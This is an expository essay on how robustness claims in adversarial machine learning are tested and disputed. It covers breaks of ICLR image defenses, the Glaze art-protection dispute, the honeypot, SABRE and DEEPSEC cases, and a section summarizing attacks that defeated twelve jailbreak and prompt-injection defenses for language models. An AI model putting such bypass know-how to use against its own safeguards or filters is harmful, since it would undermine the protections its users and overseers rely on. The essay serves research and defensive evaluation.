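Nobody can check a counterexample without the model. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine ICLR defenses in 2018, few had complete public code. Carlini and colleagues report that the three spent five times longer rebuilding the defenses than attacking them. If an attacker breaks a rebuilt model, the defender can say the copy was faulty, and an outsider can't tell who is right without the original. Access to code had improved by 2020. For all thirteen defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the defenders had published their code or supplied it on request. The attackers offered them code or adversarial examples so that the defenders could verify the breaks themselves.

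One wrong answer proves little about a randomized defense, because the model may give different answers to the same file. Even a model that is right 90% of the time on every permitted alteration will eventually fail if the attacker keeps resubmitting, and an attacker who reports only the failures will make it look much worse than it is.

When a defense is random, a counterexample can be checked by running the same file again with fresh randomness. In one version of their tests, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the same image ten times out of ten. If the model had at least an even chance of getting the image right, the probability of that would be at most 1 in 1,024. By this standard, they reduced accuracy to zero for the defense that randomly resizes and pads images, and to below 10% for stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches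 off units inside the network. Their attack averaged the gradient over several random draws at each step, so that the final alteration worked for nearly any draw. The check is now a statistical test, but it is easy to run, because a model can be tested on the same image a thousand times in an afternoon and, unlike a participant in a psychology experiment, is unaffected by earlier trials.

Randomness also makes the claim less clear. If a model is right seven times out of ten on an altered image, an attacker who gets one try will usually fail, but one who can keep trying will soon succeed. The defender has to specify which attacker the claim is about.

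Carlini and colleagues also let the defender keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the model. Random numbers drawn fresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

### What consent could add

In an adversarial collaboration, both sides agree to the procedure in advance so that the loser can't later call it unfair. A defender doesn't need to agree to the procedure that produced an adversarial example, because the example can be checked without knowing how it was found. Carlini and colleagues treat the correction as automatic. If a defender claimed 99% and later researchers brought this down to 80%, subsequent papers should report 80%, because "the original result is wrong".

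Some robustness claims can be disproved without running an attack. If an attacker may change each pixel by half the brightness range, they can turn every image into the same solid gray. No classifier can do better than guessing on that image, so any robust accuracy reported above chance at that distance is wrong.

Consent does matter when the two sides read the claim differently. Image quilting, one of the ICLR 2018 defenses, rebuilds each picture from small patches of clean images. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero. After corresponding with its designers, they added that it might be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the quilting. Both sides could be right, each about a different attacker, and a short conversation beforehand would have established which one the defenders meant. A counterexample also refutes only the reported figure, so researchers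 may still disagree about whether the idea behind the defense is good.

### Agreeing on the claim and agreeing on the attack

Adversarial collaborators in psychology agree on the whole test before they run it. If an attacker and a defender did the same, they would have to choose the attack before the defender had finished the defense. This would weaken the test, because the defender could tune the defense until that attack failed. A defender could do this honestly, because training a model against an attack is a standard way to make it robust, and the defender may believe that the model will also resist other attacks.

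Thermometer encoding, another of the ICLR 2018 defenses, failed in this way. It replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer, so that with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because the encoding changes in jumps, an attacker can't follow a gradient through it. The designers therefore built their own attack for such inputs, trained the model on the adversarial examples it produced, and tested the model with the same attack. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under that attack was 80%.

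Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% robust accuracy. They then left the model unchanged but computed the gradient using a smooth approximation of the encoding, and robust accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding achieves about 50% at the same distortion. If the two sides had agreed in advance to use the designers' attack, they would have recorded a 30-point improvement for a method that made the model about 20 points less robust.

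Choosing a better attack in advance would not solve the problem. Carlini and colleagues warn against training and testing with the same attack, even one considered the strongest available, because it is probably no longer the strongest against a model trained to resist it. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to test data, which researchers hold back until training is finished. If the defender then changes the defense, the attacker must be free to design a new attack against the new version.

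An attacker can try twenty attacks on an ordinary, non-random model and report only the one that worked, because the nineteen failures don't make the files that fooled the model any less valid. Such selective reporting would be unacceptable in psychology, where a researcher who runs twenty independent analyses of pure noise at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect. This is why psychologists preregister their analyses.

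Defenders and attackers can safely fix the claim in advance, as long as they leave the choice of attack open. They can agree on the test images, the size of the permitted changes, what the attacker knows and how many tries the attacker gets. They can also freeze the model so that nobody argues later about which version failed.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Confirming a robustness claim is much harder than refuting one. Athalye and colleagues write that an attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defense, while "a defender must show no attack can succeed". Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal for the same reason.

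Uesato and colleagues give the resulting error a name and a formula. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average worst-case loss of a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\hat{L}(\theta, a)$ the average loss measured with one particular attack $a$. The model's obscurity to that attack is the difference:

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, a) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, a)$$

Researchers usually can't compute $L$, so they can't compute the obscurity either, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. Uesato and colleagues compared the results of evaluations like those in the original papers with those of their own attacks. PixelDefend, in the table below, uses a model of natural images to move an altered picture back toward a typical one.

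| Defense | Images | Accuracy in the original kind of test | Accuracy after further attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | under 10% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | under 1% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | just under 47% |

Uesato and colleagues tried a gradient-free attack on an adversarially trained model. Used alone, it left accuracy at 51%, and only 0.2% of images fooled the model under this attack but not under the gradient attack. This is mildly encouraging, though they call it "far from conclusive". Other researchers later found a much larger gap on a different adversarially trained model, a classifier of handwritten digits. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), a new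 attack put the upper bound on its robust accuracy more than 22 points below the bound from PGD-100k, a version of the standard gradient attack.

The problem remains even when defenders try hard to break their own defenses. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, almost no defenders tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Almost all of the thirteen defenses in the paper had passed such a test, but the paper's attacks broke all thirteen. A failed attack is evidence of robustness only to the extent that it would have succeeded against a weak model, and evaluators have developed ways to check this.

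Only a certificate covers attacks that nobody has tried, but each certificate holds for just one image. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues noted that researchers usually had to design a network specially for the proof to work, and that the best defenses without proofs often had far higher estimated robustness. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) adds that practitioners often prefer adversarial training even though it provides no guarantee.

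A proof can also contain a mistake, or its code a bug, and attacks are a poor way to rule this out. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports higher accuracy under attack than certified accuracy in every comparison, as expected if the certificates are valid. It warns that this does not validate them, partly because the two figures use different denominators and measures of distance. A weak attack would also leave accuracy above the certified level even if the certificates were wrong. But one permitted alteration that fools the model on a certified image would prove that something in the certificate is wrong.

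## What remains in dispute after a break

Both sides can accept that an attack worked and still disagree about whether the attacker stayed within the threat model, whether the attacker tested the real system or a copy, who should judge success, how much damage is enough to refute the defense's claim, and whether a defense that sometimes fails is still worth having. All five disagreements arose over Glaze, a free program that artists use to stop image generators from copying their style.

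### How Glaze works

A forger can fine-tune (further train) an image generator on a few of an artist's pictures so that it makes new ones in that artist's style. In 2022, according to Scientific American, worried artists began emailing Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, computer scientists at the University of Chicago who had already built a tool against facial recognition. Their group released Glaze in March 2023.

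Glaze slightly changes a picture before the artist posts it, so that a generator trained on it learns the wrong style. The program first makes a copy $\Omega(x,T)$ of the picture $x$ in a different style $T$. A charcoal portrait might become an abstract painting in the manner of Jackson Pollock. Glaze then searches for a small change $\delta$ that brings the original close to this copy in the generator's internal representation $\mathcal{E}$:

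$$\min_{\delta}\ \big\lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{E}(\Omega(x,T))\big\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\,x) < p$$

LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a person, and $p$ is the largest difference allowed. People still see a charcoal portrait, but the generator processes it as something much more abstract.

An artist who uses Glaze alters an image to fool a model, as an attacker normally does, and researchers disagree about whether to call this a defense or an attack. The Glaze paper calls it a defense, while the papers on two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, call theirs attacks. For a robustness claim, the forger is the attacker, because the Glaze paper promises that forgers will fail to copy the artist's style.

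The first evidence was encouraging. *Glaze* (2023), which introduced the tool of the same name, reports that over 93% of the artists surveyed thought it protected their styles effectively. In all, 1,156 artists took part.

Two groups then found ways to remove the protection. Bochuan Cao and colleagues noticed that a Glazed picture changes more than an ordinary one when a program compresses and rebuilds it. Their method, IMPRESS, adjusts the picture until that change is small, to try to recover the original. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) reported that the most successful of their methods was "noisy upscaling", which adds random noise to a picture and then uses a program to enlarge it and clean up the noise. Both groups shared their findings with the Glaze team before publication, and the team published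 a reply to each.

### Whether the attack was within the threat model

An attacker can succeed at something the defender never claimed to prevent. Cao's group had tested IMPRESS on famous painters such as Monet and Van Gogh. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) objected that image generators learn these styles in their original training but have barely learned the styles of the living artists who need Glaze. They ran Cao's code on work by the living artists Karla Ortiz and Kim van Deun and found many flaws in the resulting imitations. IMPRESS also did badly on the historical painters Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin, whose paintings have smooth surfaces.

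The objection is fair. Removing Glaze from a Van Gogh proves little, because a forger who wants a fake Van Gogh can ask the generator for one. But the evidence that IMPRESS fails on other artists is thin. It consists of sample pictures for four painters, with no ratings or counts.

Hönig and colleagues designed their own study, presented at ICLR 2025, partly to meet this objection. They chose five historical artists and five contemporary ones whose styles the generator could not imitate on request. For each artist, they fine-tuned the generator once on protected pictures and once on clean ones, then asked people which imitation was better. Their success rate is the share of votes for the imitation made from protected pictures. A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a rate near 0% means it worked completely.

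Averaged over Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, noisy upscaling had a success rate of 42.2% for the historical artists and 43.5% for the contemporary ones. For Glaze alone, the published results for each artist average 43% for the historical group and 38% for the contemporary group. The Glaze team had predicted a gap in that direction, but with five artists in each group it could easily be chance.

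Fine-tuning was also in dispute. Hönig and colleagues used a popular ready-made script and found that Glaze gave much weaker protection than its designers had reported, even before any attempt to remove it. In the original evaluation, 4% of imitations from clean pictures failed and 6% of imitations from Glazed pictures succeeded. An imitation from Glazed pictures should beat one from clean pictures only if the Glazed one succeeds or the clean one fails, so it should win at most 10% of the time. With the ready-made script, it won about 22% of the time when people judged quality and 31% when they judged style.

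The Glaze team sent its own script on request. The script trained an older version of the generator than the one named in the Glaze paper, and it imitated artists less well even from unprotected pictures. A forger will use whichever script works best, so a tool that promises to protect artists has to work against more than its designers' own script. The team did not address this point in its reply.

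### Whether the attacker tested the real system

Glaze's designers say on its website that they keep the code private to make adaptive attacks harder, and they declined to share it with Hönig and colleagues. The attackers instead used the public Windows program, version 1.1.1, at its strongest settings. This meant they tested the tool artists used, but they could not control the size of the changes to the images as they could with Mist and Anti-DreamBooth.

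The defenders, the Glaze team, wrote their own version of noisy upscaling for their reply. They confirmed that it removed much of the protection from version 1 of Glaze, but complained that it badly degraded the pictures. Hönig and colleagues then gave them the original code. The Glaze team added results from that code to the reply, noting that it "does produce better quality images" than their own version. The original complaint about quality remains below the note, so readers have to work out how much of it still applies.

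New versions complicate the dispute further. Glaze 2.0 appeared after Hönig and colleagues had finished their user study. They tried the new version on the work of one artist, Stas Voloshin, who draws in the cartoon style it was supposed to protect better. Judging by eye, they found no improvement against noisy upscaling. The Glaze team found that the attack had "some impact" on 2.0 and adjusted the program again to produce version 2.1.

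Both sides say that version 2.1 is stronger. Hönig and colleagues write that it protects against the attacks they described, though they expect new attacks to get past it. The team illustrates the improvement with sample pictures and notes that the attack's effect varies widely by style. The user study's percentages are all for version 1.1.1, so they don't measure how well 2.1 works. They are still relevant to artists who posted pictures protected with the older version, because forgers may already have saved those pictures.

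### Who decides whether an imitation succeeds

An image classifier's answer can be checked against the true label, but no formula defines an artist's style. Cao's group used CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, to check whether each imitation belonged to the same genre as the original. Shan and colleagues pointed out that CLIP will usually classify even a very bad cubist painting as cubist. Removing Glaze often damages a picture, and a genre check doesn't detect that damage. The Glaze team had also used CLIP to measure success until October 2023, when it stopped because of the results of its own tests.

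Using human judges instead is difficult. Shan and colleagues argue that people recruited through online platforms often lack the expertise to judge an imitation, while professional artists can be too expensive. Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached for their study were reluctant to help show the limits of tools meant to protect them, though a few agreed that the attack had captured their styles. The Glaze team, by contrast, had recruited more than a thousand artists for its evaluation.

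Hönig and colleagues therefore recruited paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They fine-tuned the generator on 18 pictures per artist and used it to make pictures of ten subjects, such as "a golden apple" and "a castle in the jungle". Five workers compared each pair of imitations alongside samples of the artist's real work, answering one question about quality and another about style. In a pilot study, answers were barely better than random, so the researchers added a training session and some comparisons with known answers, and accepted only workers who got at least 80% of these comparisons right.

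They defend the choice of judges by pointing out that ordinary people buy art. If buyers accept an imitation, the artist can lose business whatever an expert thinks of it. This is a good argument about income, but artists also object to imitation because they identify with their style, and their own judgment seems more relevant to that harm.

The two sides also asked their judges different questions. The Glaze team showed judges several imitations and asked whether they succeeded. Hönig and colleagues object that a generator may fail to copy an artist even from clean pictures, so this method can credit the tool with a failure it didn't cause. They instead had people compare imitations made from protected pictures with imitations made from clean ones, which has the opposite weakness. If both were equally poor, the votes would split, and a score of 50% would make the defense look broken even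 though the artist had little to fear from either. Hönig and colleagues checked for this, and people rated imitations from clean pictures as at least somewhat successful in over 70% of cases.

### How much loss refutes the claim

Hönig and colleagues tested each of the three tools with no countermeasure and with four countermeasures. The table gives the average success rates with no countermeasure and with noisy upscaling, their best single method. Each rate is based on 500 votes.

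| Tool | No countermeasure: quality | No countermeasure: style | Noisy upscaling: quality | Noisy upscaling: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 11.6% | 21.8% | 45.0% | 44.0% |
| Glaze | 22.2% | 30.8% | 39.4% | 41.6% |
| Mist | 9.0% | 19.4% | 42.8% | 44.2% |

Noisy upscaling removed most, but not quite all, of the protection from all three tools. With Glaze, people still preferred the imitation made from clean pictures about 60% of the time. The standard error across the ten artists is about 4 points for quality and 3 for style, so the difference from 50% is probably real.

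Hönig and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their best methods are on average indistinguishable from imitation based on unprotected pictures. This conclusion depends on a forger who tries all four countermeasures and keeps the best result for each picture, which a real forger could certainly do. Such a forger scored 56.6% for quality and 51.2% for style against Glaze. But, as Hönig and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison allows four tries at each protected picture and only one at each unprotected picture, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that protected pictures are as useful to a forger as unprotected ones.

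The averages also hide large differences between artists. With noisy upscaling against Glaze, imitations of one contemporary artist got 12% of the votes for quality, while those of another got 54%. The generator imitated the first artist poorly even from clean pictures. Hönig and colleagues argue that a protection tool should work for every artist, because artists cannot check beforehand how well it will protect them.

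The two sides also disagree about how much the attack damages the pictures a forger wants to imitate. The Glaze team thinks noisy upscaling replaces much of a picture with the upscaler's guesses, destroying the artist's own detail along with the protection. The team expects this to matter most for faces and heavily textured work. Hönig and colleagues tested for such damage by running clean originals through the same process. People preferred the processed version 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% of the time for style, which suggests little damage on average. But the test covered only twelve pictures, two from each of six artists, and the average could hide serious damage to the textured ones.

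Whether these numbers refute Glaze depends on what it is claimed to do. They are strong evidence against a claim that at most 10% of imitations made from Glazed pictures will match those made from clean ones, but they are compatible with a claim that Glaze makes imitation somewhat harder. Before the study, neither side had said what rate of successful imitation would mean that Glaze had failed.

### Whether imperfect protection is worth having

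People who agree on every figure can still disagree about whether artists should use Glaze. Hönig and colleagues think a weak tool can harm artists by persuading them that it is safe to post work they would otherwise have kept private. Artists have to protect a picture before they post it, while a forger who has saved it can wait for a better way to remove the protection. Posting a better-protected version doesn't help if an internet archive still has the old one. Glaze's changes also make the artwork look slightly worse.

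An earlier text of the paper, reposted as *New Findings Show All Major Art Protection Tools Are Vulnerable to AI*, stated more bluntly that "having no protection tools is preferable to having insecure ones". In their current text, Hönig and colleagues say only that insecure tools may leave artists worse off than caution would have. The Glaze team took the earlier statement to be the paper's main message and rejected it. It compared Glaze to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which people find useful although none comes with a guarantee. The team argued that artists are being harmed every day and that most of them understand they will have to keep updating their tools. Its website says that Glaze is not a permanent solution and describes it as a first step while the law catches up.

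The comparison with virus scanners is weak in one respect, because updating a scanner protects the whole computer from then on, while updating Glaze does nothing for pictures that a forger already has. A tool that forgers can defeat may still deter some of them, and it might have legal value. Shan and colleagues suggest that using Glaze could count as an explicit refusal to let anyone train on a picture. US copyright law also forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to a work, though they say it is an open question whether this applies to Glaze.

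Who is right depends largely on how artists and forgers behave, and neither side offers data on this. If artists post the same work with or without Glaze, then even weak protection helps them a little. If Glaze leads many of them to post work they would have withheld, it may hurt them. The number of forgers who bother to remove it also matters. Scientific American describes an artist who got some comfort from such tools. The Glaze team could reasonably count that comfort as a benefit, while Hönig and colleagues could reasonably see it as the false sense of security they warn about.

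Later research has made the technical outlook worse for these tools. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) attacked Nightshade, a related tool that alters pictures to spoil the training of image generators. According to the University of Cambridge, their program learned from public examples what the alterations look like, recognized Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy and removed the protection. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the changes made by both Glaze and Nightshade are hard to see but consistently detectable, because they follow patterns already present in the picture. This result is less damaging, since detecting a change is easier than undoing it. Foerster still called for researchers to collaborate on better tools for artists.

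### Twelve defenses for language models

Some of the same questions arise when attackers break defenses for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, users try to get a model to do something its designers forbid. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user.

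No standard test covered all twelve defenses, so Nasr and colleagues followed the evaluation in each defense's own paper and added other benchmarks. They used several kinds of automated attack and also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The table shows what the automated attacks achieved.

| How the defense works | Defenses tested | Attack success rate |
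|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | over 95% for each |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Adds a separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, over 90% for the others |
| Relies on something the attacker doesn't know | Data Sentinel, MELON | every case for Data Sentinel, 76% or 95% for MELON |

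Nasr and colleagues warn readers not to rank the defenses by these figures, because the tests differed. PIGuard's 71% doesn't mean it is better than Circuit Breakers, which they tested on a different task with a different attack.

The attackers tested MELON under two threat models, succeeding 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. A designer who thinks full knowledge is unrealistic can use the first figure, though it is still high. Designers might also object to the computing power that Nasr and colleagues used, since a deployed model is usually one part of a larger system with other safeguards. Nasr and colleagues answer much as Athalye and colleagues had, adding that nobody should call a defense secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat it in a day.

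Judging whether an attack succeeded is also a problem. Researchers often use another model to decide whether an answer is harmful, but that model can be fooled too, so an attack may score highly without achieving anything. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. In the contest, software checked whether the model had carried out the attacker's task, which leaves less room for opinion than judging artistic style.

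The contestants defeated every defense they faced. On a subset of the tests, at least one contestant succeeded in 100% of cases, while an automated attack succeeded in 69%. The 100% figure doesn't show that a typical attacker would succeed every time.

Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both this paper and the study of Glaze, yet they and their coauthors judge imperfect filters less harshly than imperfect protection for artists. They call filters a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defense, because filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. The Glaze team said something similar about spam filters. Their two judgments are consistent, since a company can replace a filter overnight and combine it with other safeguards, whereas an artist can't take back a published picture.

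Two of the attackers had helped design defenses they broke. Chawin Sitawarin was a coauthor of StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff had published a guide to Prompt Sandwiching. In their ethics statement, Nasr and colleagues mention discussing the contest with the companies whose models they used, but do not mention consulting the designers of the other defenses.

### Which disputes resemble psychology's

The argument over who should judge an imitation is the one most like a dispute in psychology. Researchers can't measure style directly, so each side has to choose a proxy, and each proxy favors a different answer. Artists may notice failures that buyers miss, and asking about one imitation may give a different result from asking about two. The votes are also noisy, much like the estimates in the Linda experiments. No altered picture could settle this argument the way 5,700 misclassified files can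 settle a claim about a classifier.

The dispute over fine-tuning scripts resembles the one between Latham and Erez over assigned goals. Both sides in the Glaze case had fine-tuned a generator on an artist's pictures and got different results, partly because their methods differed. Hönig and colleagues found a likely cause by asking for a script and comparing it with their own, whereas Latham and Erez needed four joint experiments to find theirs. The Glaze team also learned from exchanging code that its copy of noisy upscaling was worse than the original. Two sides can often resolve a disagreement about software by sharing files, without a joint study.

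It is harder to agree afterwards on what a partial loss means. The rival camps in the consciousness study disagreed about this even though they had agreed on their tests in advance. In the Glaze dispute, the two sides had not agreed on a threshold, so one could point to how much protection noisy upscaling had removed and the other to the artists and styles that still had some protection.

The disagreement about imperfect protection is partly about values, and more data would not resolve that part. But whether Glaze changes what artists post is a question about human behavior, of a kind that psychologists often study.

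## How authors answer a break of their defense

When someone breaks a defense, its designers can accept the result, repair the defense, point out that they never claimed what the attack refuted, or argue that the attack was faulty. The Glaze team did all four. Most designers seem to accept the result, at least when the attackers write to them before publishing.

### Twelve acknowledgments out of thirteen

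The best count of these responses comes from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, in which Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry broke thirteen defenses. They wrote to the designers of all thirteen before submitting the paper. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

Tramèr and his coauthors chose thirteen defenses that had been accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and that clearly illustrated some idea. If they expected two defenses to fail in the same way, they took only one, so the thirteen are not a random sample. But they reported on every defense they had chosen at the start, so they didn't drop any that held up or whose designers objected. Three of the thirteen papers share a first author, so the twelve acknowledgments don't come from twelve separate teams.

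This figure comes only from the attackers, who summarize the replies without quoting them. They would presumably count a designer as having acknowledged the attack even if the designer replied that it worked but would never matter in practice.

Even so, twelve out of thirteen is a very high rate compared with psychology. When Isch and colleagues surveyed people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, nobody said the results had favored the other side. One reason for the difference is that the attackers asked for much less. A psychologist who loses an argument about working memory may have to give up a theory, whereas the attackers wanted the designers to accept that an evaluation had been too weak. They also wrote that some version of the same techniques might still make models more robust.

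The designers also had little to object to. All thirteen papers claimed white-box robustness, and the attackers tested each defense under its stated threat model, so no designer could reply that the attack fell outside the paper's claim. The attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and used only well-known tools.

The fault was often easy to see once someone had pointed it out. An attack searches for the change to an input that maximizes some quantity. Several designers had picked a quantity that can reach its maximum while the model still gives the right answer, so even a perfect search could fail to fool the model. A designer can admit this mistake in the test without changing their mind about the defense.

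### The honeypot defense

In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy that tempts attackers into giving themselves away. In 2020 Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues, several of whom later made Glaze, built one into an image classifier. While training the network, they taught it to misclassify any image that carried a particular pattern. Someone searching for adversarial examples should then stumble on this planted weakness, because it is the easiest one to find. The examples they end up with look, inside the network, much like images that carry the pattern. A detector measures the likeness:

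$$\mathrm{sim}(h(x), \phi) = \frac{h(x)\cdot\phi}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi\rVert}$$

$h(x)$ is the list of numbers that a hidden layer of the network computes for the image $x$. The signature $\phi$ is the average of these lists over images that carry the pattern. The detector rejects $x$ if the similarity between $h(x)$ and $\phi$ is above a threshold.

A common measure of a detector's performance is the AUC, the probability that it gives a random adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The designers reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks. Against their own strongest adaptive attacks, the AUC was still 0.76, even though these attacks could make changes 6.3 times larger than the usual limit.

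The designers of the honeypot defense shared their code with Carlini, an experienced attacker, before their paper was published. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) first tried to fool the classifier and evade the detector at once, using an adjustable weight to balance the two goals. The designers had tried the same approach without success. Carlini's attempt cut the detector's AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, and he couldn't explain why theirs had failed. The weight may have contributed to the difference. He settled on 8 after finding by trial and error that 5 was too small and 10 too big.

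His second attack dropped the weight. At each step, if the altered image already fooled the classifier, the attack worked only on evading the detector. Otherwise, it moved the image toward a wrong answer but left out any part of the move that would make the image easier to detect. The detector's AUC fell to 0.02, and at a threshold that wrongly rejected 10% of clean images, it caught no adversarial images.

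The designers had also claimed that the defense would withstand an attacker who knew the network but not the signature. Carlini got around not knowing the signature by making ordinary adversarial examples and averaging their hidden-layer values. The defense depends on such examples ending up close to the signature, so if it works as intended, their average is a good estimate of the signature.

The attacker finished the attack two and a half hours after first looking at the code, which he says is fairly typical. He published a recording of every keystroke.

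The designers responded by adding more randomness and layers to the defense, and described the new version in their published paper. Carlini writes that these changes mitigate his attack. He called his paper a *partial* break because he didn't test the new version and left open whether a stronger attack would defeat it.

Sharing the code early clearly helped. The designers learned of a fatal weakness while they could still fix it, and readers of the final paper got the repaired defense. But the exchange ended after the repair, so it didn't show how robust the repaired defense was, and the original had also looked strong until an outsider spent an afternoon on it.

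### SABRE

The designers of SABRE, another defense for image classifiers, also answered with repairs, but only after a leading security conference had accepted their paper. The main account of what followed is *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024). Carlini was the attacker, and this report relies on his account of the designers' side of the argument.

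The published results already contained signs that the evaluation was flawed. The SABRE paper claimed more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker may change each pixel by half the brightness range. The true figure can't be above 10%, the rate for guessing, because a change that large can turn every digit solid gray. The paper also reported 83% accuracy on untouched images and 94% on images under attack. The designers explained that their defense removes noise from its inputs, which makes the classifier more accurate. Carlini replied that an attacker would then do better to leave the images alone, so the attacks in the paper were weaker than no attack. He is right, since robust accuracy can't be higher than ordinary accuracy.

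Carlini then broke SABRE by changing one line of its designers' code. When a step in a defense has no usable gradient, attackers replace it with a smooth substitute, as Athalye and colleagues did with thermometer encoding. SABRE's designers had mistakenly used a substitute where the real gradient would have worked better for the attack. When Carlini removed it, accuracy fell to 0%.

The designers told Carlini that the code they had released was incomplete, and sent a new version that rounded the image's values, a step the paper had not described. Rounding does call for a substitute gradient, but the evaluation had none. Carlini added one, again by changing one line, and the defense failed a second time.

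The designers said this version was also incomplete and needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini wrote to them six times in six weeks, asking for code, a description or a pointer to the right passage in the paper. He then asked the conference's program chairs for help, which produced nothing new. He published his account on May 6, 2024, two weeks before the conference. Three weeks later the designers sent code that differed from the previous version by about 300 lines. Carlini disabled one line, and the defense failed a third time.

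By then the two sides no longer agreed on what SABRE was. The designers said they could leave the extra components out of the paper because these weren't fundamental to the method and a conference paper has limited space. Carlini thought that if the defense needed the rounding step to be secure, the paper should have described it, and if it didn't, the defense in the paper was the one he had already broken. A designer could answer that a sound method may still need extra care in a particular implementation. But the SABRE paper's evidence consisted of accuracy figures, and a reader who built the defense from the description alone would not have had the parts the designers later relied on.

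Carlini writes that in most fields, someone who thinks a result is wrong can only complain bitterly, while in security "you can just break it". For six weeks he couldn't do that, because he had nothing to break. He eventually complained on his website, although several people he respects had tried to talk him out of it.

Anyone with the code can check the first two breaks by rerunning them, because Carlini printed the lines he changed. His account of the emails gives only his side, and it is angry (he compares the paper to a hydra that grows a new head after each blow). The designers may have had reasons for the delay that he didn't know or didn't find convincing.

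The honeypot team looks better than SABRE's designers partly because Carlini tested every repair to SABRE but never tested the repair to the honeypot defense. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the honeypot team's repair was any better. The clearest difference is that the honeypot team described its changes in its paper, whereas SABRE's repairs existed only in successive releases of its code.

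### DEEPSEC and the narrower claim

DEEPSEC is a software platform for comparing attacks and defenses. Its developers used it to test many published methods and concluded that all the defenses were "more or less" effective. The methods were other people's work, so the dispute over whether this conclusion was right mattered to people beyond the two sides.

In February 2019, before the DEEPSEC paper was due to appear at a conference, Carlini (2019) posted an objection, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*, on the project's public GitHub page. DEEPSEC had generated adversarial examples for an undefended model and then tested each defended model on those images. The same shortcut had made the high-level guided denoiser look robust.

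The owner of the DEEPSEC code replied that the paper's second section already limits the study to "non-adaptive and white-box" attacks, in which the attacker knows the model but not any defense it may have, and that readers should keep this in mind. The owner added that the success of an adaptive attack depends heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given attack is the best one. This is true, but it is a reason to treat every measured accuracy as an upper bound, and a weak attack is still less informative than a strong one.

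Carlini then offered to set aside the question of what a security evaluation is, and asked only that the paper mention its limits wherever it drew a general conclusion. For example, where the paper said that most defenses could withstand "some adversarial attacks", he suggested "transfer-only attacks", meaning adversarial examples made for one model and tried on another. He was worried because a speaker at a different conference had already quoted DEEPSEC as evidence that existing defenses work in the white-box setting.

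The two sides also used "white-box" differently. DEEPSEC's developers meant that the attacker had full access to the undefended model. That May, Carlini (2019) argued in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* that a white-box attack must run directly on the defended model, even if the attacker does not adapt to the defense. By his definition, DEEPSEC had tested something much closer to a black-box attacker who never queries the defended model.

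Pointing to a limit in the original paper is a fair answer if the paper's conclusions respect that limit. DEEPSEC's conclusions didn't, at least in the sentences Carlini quotes. He says the best known attacks reduced most of the defenses in the study to 0% accuracy, so a reader who took "more or less effective" literally would have been badly misled.

Narrower wording would not have fixed the errors in the code either. Carlini checked DEEPSEC's versions of four attacks and one defense and found at least one significant flaw in each. DEEPSEC's version of the fast gradient sign method fooled a digit classifier 30.4% of the time, compared with 66% for his own version. DEEPSEC tested adversarial training with a small network and 20 passes through the data, although the method calls for a large network and 83 passes. It then reported that a weaker kind of adversarial training worked better.

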